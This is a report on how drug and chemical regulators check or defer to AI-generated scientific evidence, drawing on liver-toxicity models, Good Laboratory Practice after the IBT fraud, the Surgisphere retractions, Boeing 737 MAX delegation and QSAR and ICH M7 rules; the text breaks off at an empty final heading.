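# Human Verification and Deference to Technical Authority in Regulators' Acceptance of AI-Generated Scientific Evidence

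## What does it mean for a regulator to accept AI-generated evidence?

Regulators of medicines and chemicals decide whether a product may be sold, and on what terms, using evidence that others have produced. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must test it and send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review them. The agency's drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself", apart from limited research on standards, according to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also assesses files that companies compile, as, for the most part, do the authorities that regulate pesticides and industrial chemicals.

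AI models now produce some of what goes into those files. AI-generated evidence means data, measurements, predictions or analyses that an AI model wholly or partly produced and that someone offers to support a regulatory decision. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies, defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. Most of this AI is machine learning, in which a program gets better at a task by training on data. It ranges from small models that score a chemical structure to the large language models behind chatbots. Under an executive order, US federal agencies have written "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" since September 2026 (FDA, 2026), but this report uses "AI".

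A regulator that accepts AI-generated evidence may count a model's prediction as one item among many, use it in place of a study, or let it settle the question alone. In each case, the reviewer may have checked the finding or deferred. Deference means accepting a finding because of who or what produced it, without checking the finding itself. Every agency needs some deference to function.

### The route of one finding

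Suppose a company has a new compound and a model predicts it will not harm the liver. Liver injury is a leading reason why drugs fail in development or leave the market, and the older tests for it are weak. Evangelista, Nelson and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Learning-Based Models to Predict Drug-Induced Liver Injury (DILI)* that animal studies miss 40 to 45 per cent of the liver toxicity that later appears in clinical trials.

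The finding starts with older drugs that experts have classified as harmful or harmless to the liver, using case reports, drug labels and registries of liver injury. One such list, DILIst, holds 1,279 drugs, of which 768 count as harmful. The model's developers train it to link chemical structure to those labels. The model then calculates a score from the new compound's structure, and a cut-off turns the score into "no liver concern". A toxicologist at the company puts that phrase into a report, perhaps beside results from cell tests and a rat study, and the company sends the report to FDA with its application to begin trials in people. FDA reviewers read the report, question the company, and decide whether the trial may start, at what dose, and how closely the investigators must monitor the volunteers' livers.

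Each handover leaves out some of the uncertainty. Evangelista and colleagues point out that a "harmless" label often means only that nobody has reported harm, which is weak evidence of safety for a recent or rarely used drug. Almost none of the lists include dose, so a model trained on them estimates whether a molecule is the kind that injures livers without accounting for how much a patient will take. The claim that a drug "will not harm the liver" is therefore already stronger than the model's output can support.

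Models can also be used at other points on the same route. Image software can score slides of liver tissue from the animal study. In the trial itself, a model can analyse the results or sort the participants. In one of FDA's hypothetical cases, a model identifies the low-risk patients who may go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. Once the drug is on sale, models help find, sort and process reports of suspected side effects, work known as pharmacovigilance. A language model may also draft the company's report.

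FDA's draft guidance excludes that last use, along with drug discovery, but only where the drafting does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. This condition could matter a good deal, because a summary that omits two patients with raised liver enzymes changes the evidence, even if writing it looked like a clerical task.

The questions a reviewer should ask about the liver prediction depend on its context of use, meaning the exact question the model's output helps to answer and its role in the answer. The company may have used the score to choose which of forty candidate molecules to make first, or it may offer the score as a reason to skip an animal study. In slides that give personal views, Weida Tong, a scientist at FDA's National Center for Toxicological Research, similarly distinguishes predicting safety for drug discovery from predicting it for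 an application to start human trials. FDA's draft framework assigns each context of use a model risk, which combines the output's influence on the decision with the harm if the decision is wrong.

### What "human oversight" runs together

Nearly everyone who writes about AI evidence asks for human oversight. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), repeats three terms from the European Commission. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision the system makes, a human "on the loop" takes part in its design and monitors its operation, and a human "in command" decides whether and when to use it. These terms describe a person's role, but not whether anyone has found out if the prediction about the liver is true. To answer that question, it helps to separate five things.

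Validation means testing a model in advance, on cases with known answers, to learn how well it does a stated task. (Machine-learning engineers also use the word for a tuning step during development, a usage FDA avoids, and software departments use it for showing that a computer system meets its specification.) FDA scientists did this for DeepDILI, a model that predicts whether drugs will harm the liver. *Adaptability of AI for safety evaluation in regulatory science* (Connor, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers trained it on 753 drugs that reached the market before 1997 and tested it on 249 later ones. It classified 68.7 per cent of the later drugs correctly. Since 150 of the 249 were harmful, answering "harmful" every time would have scored 60 per cent.

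The model's performance also varied widely around the average. The correlation between its predictions and the true results (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing) was 0.538 for drugs from 1999 to 2001 but 0.106 for those from 2008 to 2019, and retraining the model on newer drugs brought no general improvement. So the model's applicability domain, the range of cases for which testers have shown its predictions to be reliable, may not include a compound designed last year. Validation revealed this limitation, but it gives no direct evidence about the compound in question.

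Independent verification checks a particular finding by a route that does not depend on the model. For the liver prediction, this could mean exposing human liver cells to the compound at realistic concentrations. Such a check can succeed even if nobody ever validated the model. In a simpler FDA example from manufacturing, a vision system inspects the fill level of every vial while staff separately measure a sample from each batch. A wrong fill could have serious consequences, yet FDA rates the model risk as medium instead of high because the separate measurement reduces reliance on the model.

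Some checks resemble verification but fall short of it. Tong notes that the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences independently reproduced DeepDILI, which is good evidence about the software but not about a new molecule. Agreement from a second model has some value, and Evangelista and colleagues recommend looking for it, while warning that disagreement between models is a sign of uncertainty and should not reassure anyone. But DILIst merges several earlier lists, and two models trained on overlapping lists can make the same mistake.

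Human review means that a person examines a model's output and accepts, changes or rejects it. Review does not always include verification. A toxicologist who reads "no liver concern", finds nothing odd about the structure and initials the page has reviewed the finding, while a colleague who also compares it with the cell data has verified it. CIOMS states that review by itself does not guarantee accurate outputs, and that generative models can produce coherent, convincing falsehoods that deceive the people assigned to catch them. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong.

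Accountability means that a named person or firm must answer for a finding and bear the consequences if it is wrong, and it can exist even when nobody checked the finding. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in a client alert, *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), that false AI-generated data in an FDA submission may count as a material misrepresentation whatever the company intended. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) argue in *Research with AI Agents*, an article on medical research, that only people who are actually able to check a result can bear responsibility for it. The two positions are compatible, but uncomfortably so, because the law can hold a firm liable for a prediction that nobody in the firm was able to judge.

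A documented decision pathway is a record of data, model version, settings, outputs, reviews and overrides that lets an outsider retrace how a result was reached. A result can be wrong even when the record is complete, but investigators need the record to find out why. If a company tests a compound in liver cells but nobody notes which version of the model made the prediction, the finding adds nothing usable to the model's track record, even though it may be sound.

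### Authority and evidence

A regulator that relied on no one else would have to repeat every study and recalibrate every instrument it used. In practice, reviewers trust laboratories, statistical software and measuring devices because each has a track record relevant to the work it is doing. This trust becomes a problem when an AI model appears to have a relevant track record but does not.

Fluency is the most obvious case. People reasonably take a well-organised toxicology summary with references as a sign that its author knows the subject, because a human usually needs that knowledge to write one, but a language model does not. Lotz and Wenzel cite work on current models with web search in which roughly a quarter to a half of the citations pointed to a real and relevant source that did not support the specific claim. A reviewer who only confirms that the references exist would miss all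 of these errors.

Benchmark scores are real evidence, but only of how a model performs on the benchmark. A hypothetical model flags 80 per cent of harmful compounds and clears 80 per cent of harmless ones. Among 1,000 compounds of which 600 are harmful, about the proportion in DILIst, it clears 320 harmless compounds and 120 harmful ones, so 27 per cent of the compounds it clears are harmful. If only 100 of the 1,000 are harmful, it clears 720 harmless compounds and 20 harmful ones, so the figure falls below 3 per cent, although the model's score is the same. A reviewer needs to know how often a "safe" verdict is wrong among compounds like the one in the file, which cannot be calculated from the score without an estimate of how common harm is among them.

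A developer's reputation may be evidence of how carefully its engineers work, but not of how a drug affects the liver. Some past approvals do justify reliance. Qualification is a regulator's advance ruling that any company may rely on a tool for one context of use, and Connor and colleagues explain that FDA reviewers then need not go through the supporting data again. The reviewers are deferring to the agency's earlier examination of the evidence, which justifies relying on the tool only within that context of use. If a tool was accepted for ranking drug candidates, that acceptance is not a reason to trust it in place of an animal study.

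### Treat it as an instrument, or check every output

One view is that regulators should accept reliable models the way laboratories accept instruments. Lotz and Wenzel observe that technicians validate a blood analyser against reference standards and do not re-check it at every use. Tong defends this view by asking why anyone should expect more transparency from AI than from other regulated tools, or demand identical outputs from a machine when human experts do not reproduce their own. By Tong's count, rat studies predict human liver injury with less than 50 per cent accuracy, against about 70 per cent for DeepDILI. However, the direct comparisons are uneven. Of the three sets of compounds, the two with the largest gains over animal studies contained only 16 and 11 compounds. Tong would still place conditions on acceptance, and asks in the slides for a clearly defined applicability domain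 and supporting evidence.

The analogy with an analyser holds best where the task is fixed. An analyser measures something present in the sample, and a chemist can prepare a standard with a known amount of it, but a liver model extrapolates to molecules that nobody has given to a patient. The analogy fits AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step work by themselves) even less well. Lotz and Wenzel note that an agent doing research gets a different task with every call, and they consider how to validate one an open question.

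The opposing school wants a qualified person to check every output. Crowell & Moring describe human review by someone who can independently assess accuracy and completeness as the legal backstop across regulatory systems. They argue that AI errors are hard to detect and hard to attribute afterwards, and that outputs can be "plausible in form but wrong in substance". Their concern is legal exposure, but a scientist could share their reasoning. An expert can check a side-effect report against the original letter in a few minutes, but nobody can tell from a chemical structure whether a model has correctly predicted a compound's effect on the liver. A reviewer can verify that prediction only by running the experiment the model was meant to replace.

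Trusting an AI prediction too much or too little can do harm. If the liver prediction is wrong and everyone accepts it, volunteers in the trial may suffer injuries that closer monitoring would have caught early, and if the drug reaches the market, it may injure many more people. If the regulator demands a full animal study regardless, the company spends time and money and uses animals on a test that itself misses a large share of the harm, and patients wait longer for the drug. A false prediction of harm also does damage, but it seldom reaches a regulator because the company simply drops a compound that might have worked. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), written jointly with FDA, lists shorter time to market and less animal testing among the expected benefits of AI, and unnecessary checks would reduce both benefits.

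CIOMS adds that a poor system can create more work than it saves if staff must spend their time understanding and correcting its output. It also shows how much the stakes vary within a single department. A program that misses some duplicate reports in a very large database does little or no harm to patients, whereas late detection of a serious side effect in a drug that millions take is rare but can be a public health disaster. CIOMS advises starting with a high proportion of human checks, reducing them as the system's measured performance in routine use justifies it, and returning to full review when performance slips.

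## How do regulators check studies that companies run themselves?

Regulators check company studies mainly by controlling how laboratories and hospitals run and record them. Repeating the studies is seldom practical, because a two-year rat study would take another two years and a second trial in 10,000 patients would expose 10,000 more people to an unproven drug. So an agency sets rules for conducting studies, inspects some of the sites, and otherwise relies on the reports it receives. Much of this system dates from the late 1970s, when US agencies learned how little they knew about the laboratories that produced those reports.

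### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Illinois, was then the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies for scores of companies, or 35 to 40 per cent of all tests done in the country's private laboratories. Its largest customer, the chemical company Monsanto, hired it in 1969 to run a two-year study of whether PCBs, a family of insulating chemicals, harmed rats.

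Conditions in the animal rooms made reliable data impossible. Wild rats got in, chewed the feet of the caged animals and interbred with escaped ones, until technicians could not tell which were which. Staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, later testified that nobody had weighed the animals for long stretches, and that the head of the toxicology laboratory, Paul Wright, made up the missing weights "out of his head". Wright had come to IBT from Monsanto and later returned there. In 1975, at the request of a Monsanto manager, IBT changed a draft's description of one PCB product from "slightly tumorigenic" to "does not appear to be carcinogenic".

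The finished reports looked rigorous and showed none of this. FDA staff began to scrutinise IBT in 1976 after finding inconsistent data in one study. The eventual indictment concerned an antibacterial agent that FDA had approved for soaps and lotions based on IBT's reports. It alleged that the defendants had under-reported animal deaths and had presented a study as lasting 24 months although many of the animals had been in it for much less time. In 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted three former IBT officials. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, had registered some products based on falsified IBT data, and it acknowledged that many of them needed lengthy retesting.

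The companies that paid for the studies were a poor safeguard. IBT's president told Monsanto in 1977 that what had happened in the lab's studies was probably fraud, yet Monsanto still cited IBT's PCB studies as evidence of safety in 1979, 1983 and 1985.

### What Good Laboratory Practice requires

FDA published its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) regulations on 22 December 1978. FDA said it had found during inspections that laboratories had not conducted some safety studies acceptably, so the data could not always establish that a product was safe. EPA set similar standards for pesticides and industrial chemicals in 1983.

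The regulations put one scientist, the study director, in charge of each study. The director has overall responsibility for its technical conduct and for interpreting, analyzing, documenting and reporting the results, and signs the final report. Requiring one named person to answer for the whole study matters a great deal at a laboratory like IBT, where work passed between departments and a manager could fill gaps in a table.

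A quality-assurance unit checks the study director's work. Its members work for the same laboratory but must be independent of the people running that study. They inspect the study while it is under way, report problems to management, and compare the final report with the original records. They also sign a statement in the report that gives the dates of their inspections. They do not judge whether the study's question was sensible or whether its conclusion is right.

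The laboratory must also keep its raw data, meaning the original worksheets, notes and instrument records needed to reconstruct the study. Staff record observations promptly, then date and sign them. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible and give a reason. The laboratory archives these records for a fixed number of years, along with tissue samples and slides, so that a pathologist who doubts a finding can re-examine the tissue.

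Government inspectors then visit the laboratory. They look at the animal rooms, and they can choose a finished study and trace a number in the report back to the cage, the animal and the technician who recorded it. FDA will not consider a study from a laboratory that refuses inspection, and it can also disqualify a laboratory. By 1984 its inspectors had found that a large majority of toxicology laboratories were following the rules, and the agency proposed to relax them.

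ENSSER, a European network of scientists, argues that governments should have responded to IBT by creating independent testing. Instead, it says, they adopted GLP, a quality-management system that the industry's own contractors operate and that does not guarantee good science. ENSSER also points to a second fraud, at Craven Labs in the 1990s, well after the rules were introduced. The criticism is fair but incomplete. A laboratory can follow every GLP rule and still use too few animals to detect a rare cancer. But an outsider who has the laboratory's records can see how many animals there were and what happened to them, which FDA reviewers could not do from an IBT report.

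### Accepting tests from other countries

Companies often sell the same chemical in many countries. To avoid repeat testing, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, has run a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data since 1981. If a laboratory in one participating country tests a chemical by an agreed OECD method and under GLP, the authorities in the others must accept the data. The OECD says that all 38 members and seven other countries take part, and its estimates of the yearly savings range from 309 million to 410 million euros. The system also reduces duplicate animal tests.

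An authority in Germany may have to accept a rat study from a laboratory in India that no German official has visited. It can do so because Indian inspectors monitor the laboratory and an OECD team has evaluated those inspectors. A country outside OECD first joins the system for mutual acceptance of data provisionally, and gets full status only after such an evaluation. OECD also treats a successful evaluation of a member's national monitoring programme as the condition that obliges other countries to accept its data.

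This arrangement relies on deference, but someone has checked each layer of it. It would fail if a national inspectorate began passing laboratories that it had not properly examined, because the data would enter files in every participating country before anyone noticed. Other authorities would then want to send their own inspectors or ask for repeat studies, and the savings would be lost. Political pressure on an inspectorate could do the same damage even if no laboratory committed fraud.

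The duty to accept data leaves each authority free to draw its own conclusions, so two countries can set different safe levels from the same study. The duty also depends on an agreed test method. *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, a case study from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), describes the agreed methods and GLP together as the basis on which countries must accept each other's results. Such a system doesn't automatically cover model predictions, and computer predictions of toxicity had to gain acceptance by another route.

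### Clinical trials and the patients' data

Trials in people are harder to supervise than rat studies, because hundreds of hospitals may each enrol a few patients. Inspectors visit only some of these sites, and reviewers tend to pick the ones that could affect the result most, such as a hospital that enrolled many patients or reported unusually good outcomes. Inspectors compare the data the company submitted with the hospital's records, which can reveal a patient who did not meet the entry criteria or an unreported side effect.

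A company can pass inspection with accurate data and still choose the analysis that makes its drug look best. If it tests a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of appearing significant, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Regulators therefore expect the company to name its main outcome, and to say how its analysis will handle patients who drop out, before anyone knows which patients received the drug. Reviewers can then compare the analysis the company submits with the one it planned.

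The US and European agencies differ in what they do next. The FDA requires companies to submit each patient's data in a standard electronic format. Its statisticians can rerun the main analysis and then try others, for example by leaving out one hospital or counting dropouts as treatment failures. This lets the agency see, before it decides on the drug, whether the benefit disappears under a reasonable alternative analysis.

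EMA has mostly worked from the company's own analysis. Its reviewers question that analysis closely and can ask for the underlying data, but companies still submit summaries, or patient listings as PDF files, which reviewers cannot easily analyse, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. In July 2022 the agency launched a pilot in which companies volunteer to send the data in usable form. By December 2025 it had selected thirteen applications for the pilot, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026), a small number for an agency that assesses dozens of new medicines every year.

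The early results were encouraging, although they consist largely of opinions. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. In a survey of participants, 83 per cent of respondents saw added value in having the data at the start, and 93 per cent saw value in using the data to choose which trial sites to inspect. Respondents expected better understanding of the file and fewer questions to the company, and thought that statistical analysis helped most where the balance of benefit and risk was contentious. The survey does not show how often a reanalysis would have changed a decision. The pilot also showed that national agencies had limited knowledge of the data standards and needed more statistical programmers.

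EMA now intends to move from the pilot to systematic submission of patient-level data for medicines that the EU authorises centrally. The HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group's *NDSG workplan 2026-2028* (2026) schedules this change, with a follow-up report due in the second quarter of 2027. A headline in the trade publication Pink Sheet described the goal as "US-style" routine submission by 2028. EMA is also trying out electronic data from animal studies. By the end of 2025, it had received such data with 27 applications and analysed 15 of them.

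The timetable follows the reform of EU medicines law. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the new regulation and directive appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026 and enter into force on 23 December, with most provisions applying from December 2028. The European Commission originally proposed that companies submit patient-level data with every initial application. A negotiating draft from October 2024, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), instead had companies supply supporting raw data when the authority requests them. If the final law kept that wording, routine reanalysis in Europe will depend on how often authorities request the data. The same draft requires qualified experts to draw up and sign the detailed summaries in an application, so a named person vouches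 for the company's account even if nobody reanalyses the data.

### Surgisphere

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were trying against COVID-19. It used the records of 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, including 14,888 who had taken one of the drugs, and linked the drugs to a higher risk of death in hospital. The records, which no outsider could inspect, came from Surgisphere, a small US analytics company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. Within days, the World Health Organization put its hydroxychloroquine trials on hold because of the findings, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*.

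Outside researchers soon doubted that Surgisphere could have collected so much patient data so quickly, according to *COVID-19 Upset*, a report from the cardiology news service TCTMD. The paper's other three authors commissioned an independent review, but the reviewers withdrew after Surgisphere, citing confidentiality, refused to hand over the full dataset, its client contracts and its audit report. The three authors then retracted the paper, writing in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". The journal announced the retraction on 4 June, 13 days after publication. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a second paper, on heart disease and blood-pressure drugs, which used Surgisphere records from 169 hospitals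 on three continents, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Retraction of Two Published Studies Related to COVID-19 From Lancet, NEJM* (2020).

The papers had well-known cardiologists as authors and went through peer review at two of the most respected medical journals. But three of the four authors had not independently verified the data, and peer reviewers normally read a manuscript without seeing patient records. If a company had submitted the same study to FDA, the agency's reviewers could have demanded the patient-level data and refused to rely on the study without them.

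On 5 June 2020, a day after the *Lancet* retraction, the investigators of RECOVERY, a large British randomised trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine had not reduced deaths among hospital patients. That result does not excuse relying on Surgisphere. WHO had paused its own trial of the drug, the kind of study needed to find out whether it worked, because of data that nobody could check.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

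Deference is more deliberate in aircraft certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises selected employees of Boeing and other manufacturers to determine on its behalf whether a design meets the safety rules. FAA engineers handle some items themselves, especially new or critical ones, and oversee the rest of the work.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During development it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low-speed flight. The US Department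 of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. Key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change, although the agency's flight-test staff did.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reached a similar conclusion in October 2019. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In its final report of September 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees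 who responded perceived potential undue pressure.

Delegation still has serious defenders. Manufacturers' engineers often know a system better than any government employee could. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded that the certification system, including delegation, was effective and had contributed to a very good safety record. Congress seems to have accepted much of this. Its reform law of December 2020 kept delegation but gave the FAA a say over which individuals may act on the agency's behalf and made it illegal for companies to interfere with them.

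A regulator has to know what it is delegating, though the official findings do not show that it must do every check itself. The FAA relied partly on an outdated description of MCAS when it decided how closely to examine the system, and the people best placed to correct that description worked for a company that wanted certification quickly.

### What carries over to AI

Most of the GLP safeguards can apply to AI-generated evidence with little change. The equivalent of raw data is the training data, the exact model version, the inputs, the settings and the unedited output. With these, a reviewer can repeat the whole procedure in an afternoon, which is impossible with a rat study. A developer who refuses access on grounds of confidentiality puts the regulator in the position of Surgisphere's reviewers, and the regulator can respond as FDA does to a laboratory that turns away its inspectors.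 Repeating the run shows only that the model gave that answer, so it is closer to auditing a report than to independent verification.

A separate checker, such as the quality unit, is also useful for auditing both tables of measurements and documents drafted by AI. The 737 MAX case shows that the checker needs current information. If FDA reviewers rate a model's risk as low because it supplies one minor item of evidence, and the company later uses an updated version to replace a study, the original rating is out of date, as the FAA's view of MCAS was.

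The study director's role is harder to reproduce for AI findings. A study director can walk into the animal room, look at the slides and recognise when something is off. One person can sign for an AI finding, but may not be able to check it in this way. Lotz and Wenzel hold that only people able to check a result can bear responsibility for it. That condition is easy to meet for a rat study, but much harder to meet for a prediction of liver effects based on chemical structure alone.

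GLP also relies on scientists understanding the method. Toxicologists know how a rat study usually goes wrong (sick animals, a wrong dose, careless records), so the rules direct inspectors to those problems. A model may fail for reasons nobody has seen before, even when every record is complete and every procedure was followed. DeepDILI's weak results on newer drugs did not come from a breach of procedure, so an inspector would not have found the problem in its logs.

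## How were computer predictions accepted as evidence before modern AI?

Regulators had to judge evidence from computers long before modern AI. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA before manufacturing a new industrial chemical, but it did not have to test the chemical first. EPA scientists had 90 days to act, often with little more information than the chemical's structure. They estimated toxicity from similar chemicals that had already been tested, and over time they turned many of these comparisons into formulas and then into software.

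### From structure to toxicity

Toxicologists call such a formula a structure-activity relationship, or a quantitative one (QSAR) if it yields a number. A simple QSAR estimates how much of a pollutant will kill fish. The Dutch toxicologist Könemann tested 50 industrial pollutants on guppies and in 1981 published the line that best fitted the results:

log(1/LC50) = 0.871 × log P − 4.87

LC50 is the concentration, in micromoles per litre of water, that kills half the fish. P is the ratio in which the chemical divides between octanol, an oily alcohol, and water, so it measures how readily the chemical moves from water into fat. The formula gives an LC50 of about 1,300 micromoles per litre when log P is 2, and about 24 when log P is 4. It works because the pollutants in Könemann's set harm fish mainly by building up in cell membranes. A chemical that also attacks proteins can be far more poisonous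 than the formula predicts, and a user could not tell this from the calculation alone.

No single property predicts whether a chemical will damage DNA, so modellers base their predictions on parts of the molecule. They have unusually good data to learn from because laboratories have run the Ames test on thousands of chemicals. In this test, which dates from the 1970s, technicians take bacteria that cannot grow without a particular nutrient, expose them to a chemical, and count the colonies that have mutated and no longer need the nutrient.

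In a rule-based model, chemists list the molecular fragments that they know can lead to DNA damage, which toxicologists call structural alerts. One is the aromatic amine, a nitrogen group attached to a ring of carbon atoms, which enzymes in the liver can convert into a form that binds to DNA. The program searches each new structure for the alerts on its list. A statistical model starts from the test results instead. The program breaks every tested molecule into fragments and calculates a weight for each fragment from how often the molecules containing it caused mutations. Many such models then use the formula

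probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is a constant plus the weights of the fragments in the new molecule. In an invented case, the constant is −2, one fragment adds 3 and another subtracts 0.5. Then z is 0.5 and the probability that the molecule causes mutations is 62 per cent. Wassenaar, Minnema and colleagues (2024), in *The role of trust in the use of artificial intelligence*, count QSARs as machine learning, since they too learn patterns from past observations.

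The two kinds of model tend to make different mistakes. A rule-based program misses a dangerous fragment that no chemist has listed, while a statistical program can give a high weight to a harmless fragment because it often occurs beside a dangerous one.

### The OECD principles

In November 2004 the OECD agreed on five principles for judging whether a model is fit for regulatory use. Its *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) explains how assessors should apply them.

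A model needs a defined endpoint, meaning a property that a laboratory can measure by a stated method. An Ames test result easily meets this condition. The property that DeepDILI predicts, "harmful to the liver", is defined much more loosely.

The algorithm must be unambiguous, so that someone else can reproduce the prediction. Developers of commercial software often keep part of the algorithm secret. The OECD lets assessors decide whether this is acceptable for a given purpose, since an assessor who can run the program can reproduce its results without seeing the full algorithm.

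The developers must define the model's applicability domain, the range of chemicals it is meant to cover. For Könemann's line, the domain would exclude chemicals that react with proteins. A developer can usually improve a model's score by narrowing its domain, so the score is meaningful only alongside the domain.

A model must also have suitable measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity. Goodness-of-fit is how closely the model matches the data used to build it, robustness is how stable it is when some of those data are left out, and predictivity is how well it performs on chemicals that were not used to build it. Predictivity matters most to a regulator, but it is easy to inflate. The final score will be too high if developers look at the outside test chemicals while they are still choosing between versions of the model. According to the 2023 framework, scientists still do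 not agree on how to measure predictivity.

Finally, a model should have a mechanistic interpretation "if possible". An alert for aromatic amines has one, because chemists know how these compounds reach DNA. Because of the phrase "if possible", a model that nobody can interpret can still qualify if it meets the other four conditions.

Nearly twenty years of use showed that these principles were not enough, because a valid model can still produce an unacceptable prediction. In 2023 the OECD therefore added four principles for individual predictions. The input must be correct, the substance must lie within the applicability domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the outcome must suit the regulatory purpose. To judge reliability, an assessor tries to reproduce the prediction, checks how the model performed on similar substances, and considers whether the result makes sense given what is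 known of the mechanism. The assessor can rate the uncertainty of each element as low, medium or high and give more weight to the critical ones. If a substance clearly falls outside the domain, the assessor should normally stop assessing the prediction. The OECD also warns that "no alert" may mean only that the model has no information about part of the molecule.

An assessor can reuse the completed checklist for a model but must assess each new prediction. The regulator therefore defers to an earlier examination of the software, as in qualification, but still checks whether the software suits the case at hand. This process falls short of independent verification.

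Regulators have mostly given these models a limited role. Wassenaar and colleagues at the Dutch public health institute report that assessors use them mainly to screen chemicals and decide which to examine first. *New Approach Methodologies (NAMs) to Support Regulatory Decisions for Chemical Safety*, a report for the UK Food Standards Agency by Carramusa, Mune and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about non-animal methods in general. These methods have replaced animal studies for some local effects, such as eye irritation, but the team did not expect this soon for effects that involve several organs.

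### Impurities in drugs

In one well-established case, checking whether impurities in a drug can damage DNA, a computer prediction can replace a laboratory test altogether. Synthetic drugs contain traces of other chemicals, left over from manufacture or formed as the drug ages. Some can damage DNA at doses too small to have any other effect. Companies may have to assess many possible impurities for one drug, and making enough of each to test would take time and money.

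The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree common standards, adopted M7, a guideline on mutagenic impurities in drugs, in 2014. The current text, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (2023), sets a default limit of 1.5 micrograms a day for a mutagenic impurity in a drug that patients take for more than ten years. At that limit, the theoretical risk is one extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. The guideline calls this estimate highly hypothetical and considers the real risk much lower.

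A company first searches for existing test results on the impurity. If there are none, it runs two models, one rule-based and one statistical, that predict the outcome of an Ames test. If neither model produces an alert, the company may treat the impurity as non-mutagenic, and the guideline recommends no further testing.

After a relevant alert, the company can either keep the impurity below the limit or run a real Ames test on it. A properly conducted negative test overrules the prediction. If the test is positive, the company must control the impurity or investigate further. The company can also dismiss an alert if the drug itself contains the same fragment in the same position and has tested negative.

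When the two models disagree, the company lacks the two negative results that would clear the impurity. It can treat the impurity as suspect, or an expert can examine the conflict and write a rationale for overruling the alert. According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers on assessment and control of DNA reactive impurities*, a company also cannot clear an impurity on one model's negative result alone if the impurity is outside the other model's applicability domain. An expert can compare it with similar chemicals that have Ames results, consider whether its structure could react with DNA, or run another model of the same type that covers it.

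A false prediction that an impurity is safe could expose patients to far more of a mutagen than the default limit allows. If a patient takes 500 milligrams of a drug a day, the ordinary rules let an impurity reach 0.15 per cent, or 750 micrograms, before the company has to justify its safety. That is 500 times the default limit for a mutagen. But regulators have good reasons to accept the risk. The endpoint is narrow, the data are plentiful, chemists understand the mechanism, and a cheap laboratory test can settle doubtful cases. The drug itself still goes through laboratory testing. Few of these conditions hold for a prediction that a new drug will not harm the liver.

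The procedure also depends on which chemicals the company thinks to check. In July 2018, regulators began recalling valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, after finding NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, in batches from the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai. NDMA belongs to a group of chemicals that the guideline singles out as especially potent, and a literature search would have revealed the hazard immediately. However, the manufacturer had not realised that its new production process could form NDMA, so nobody had looked it up.

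### Does expert review help?

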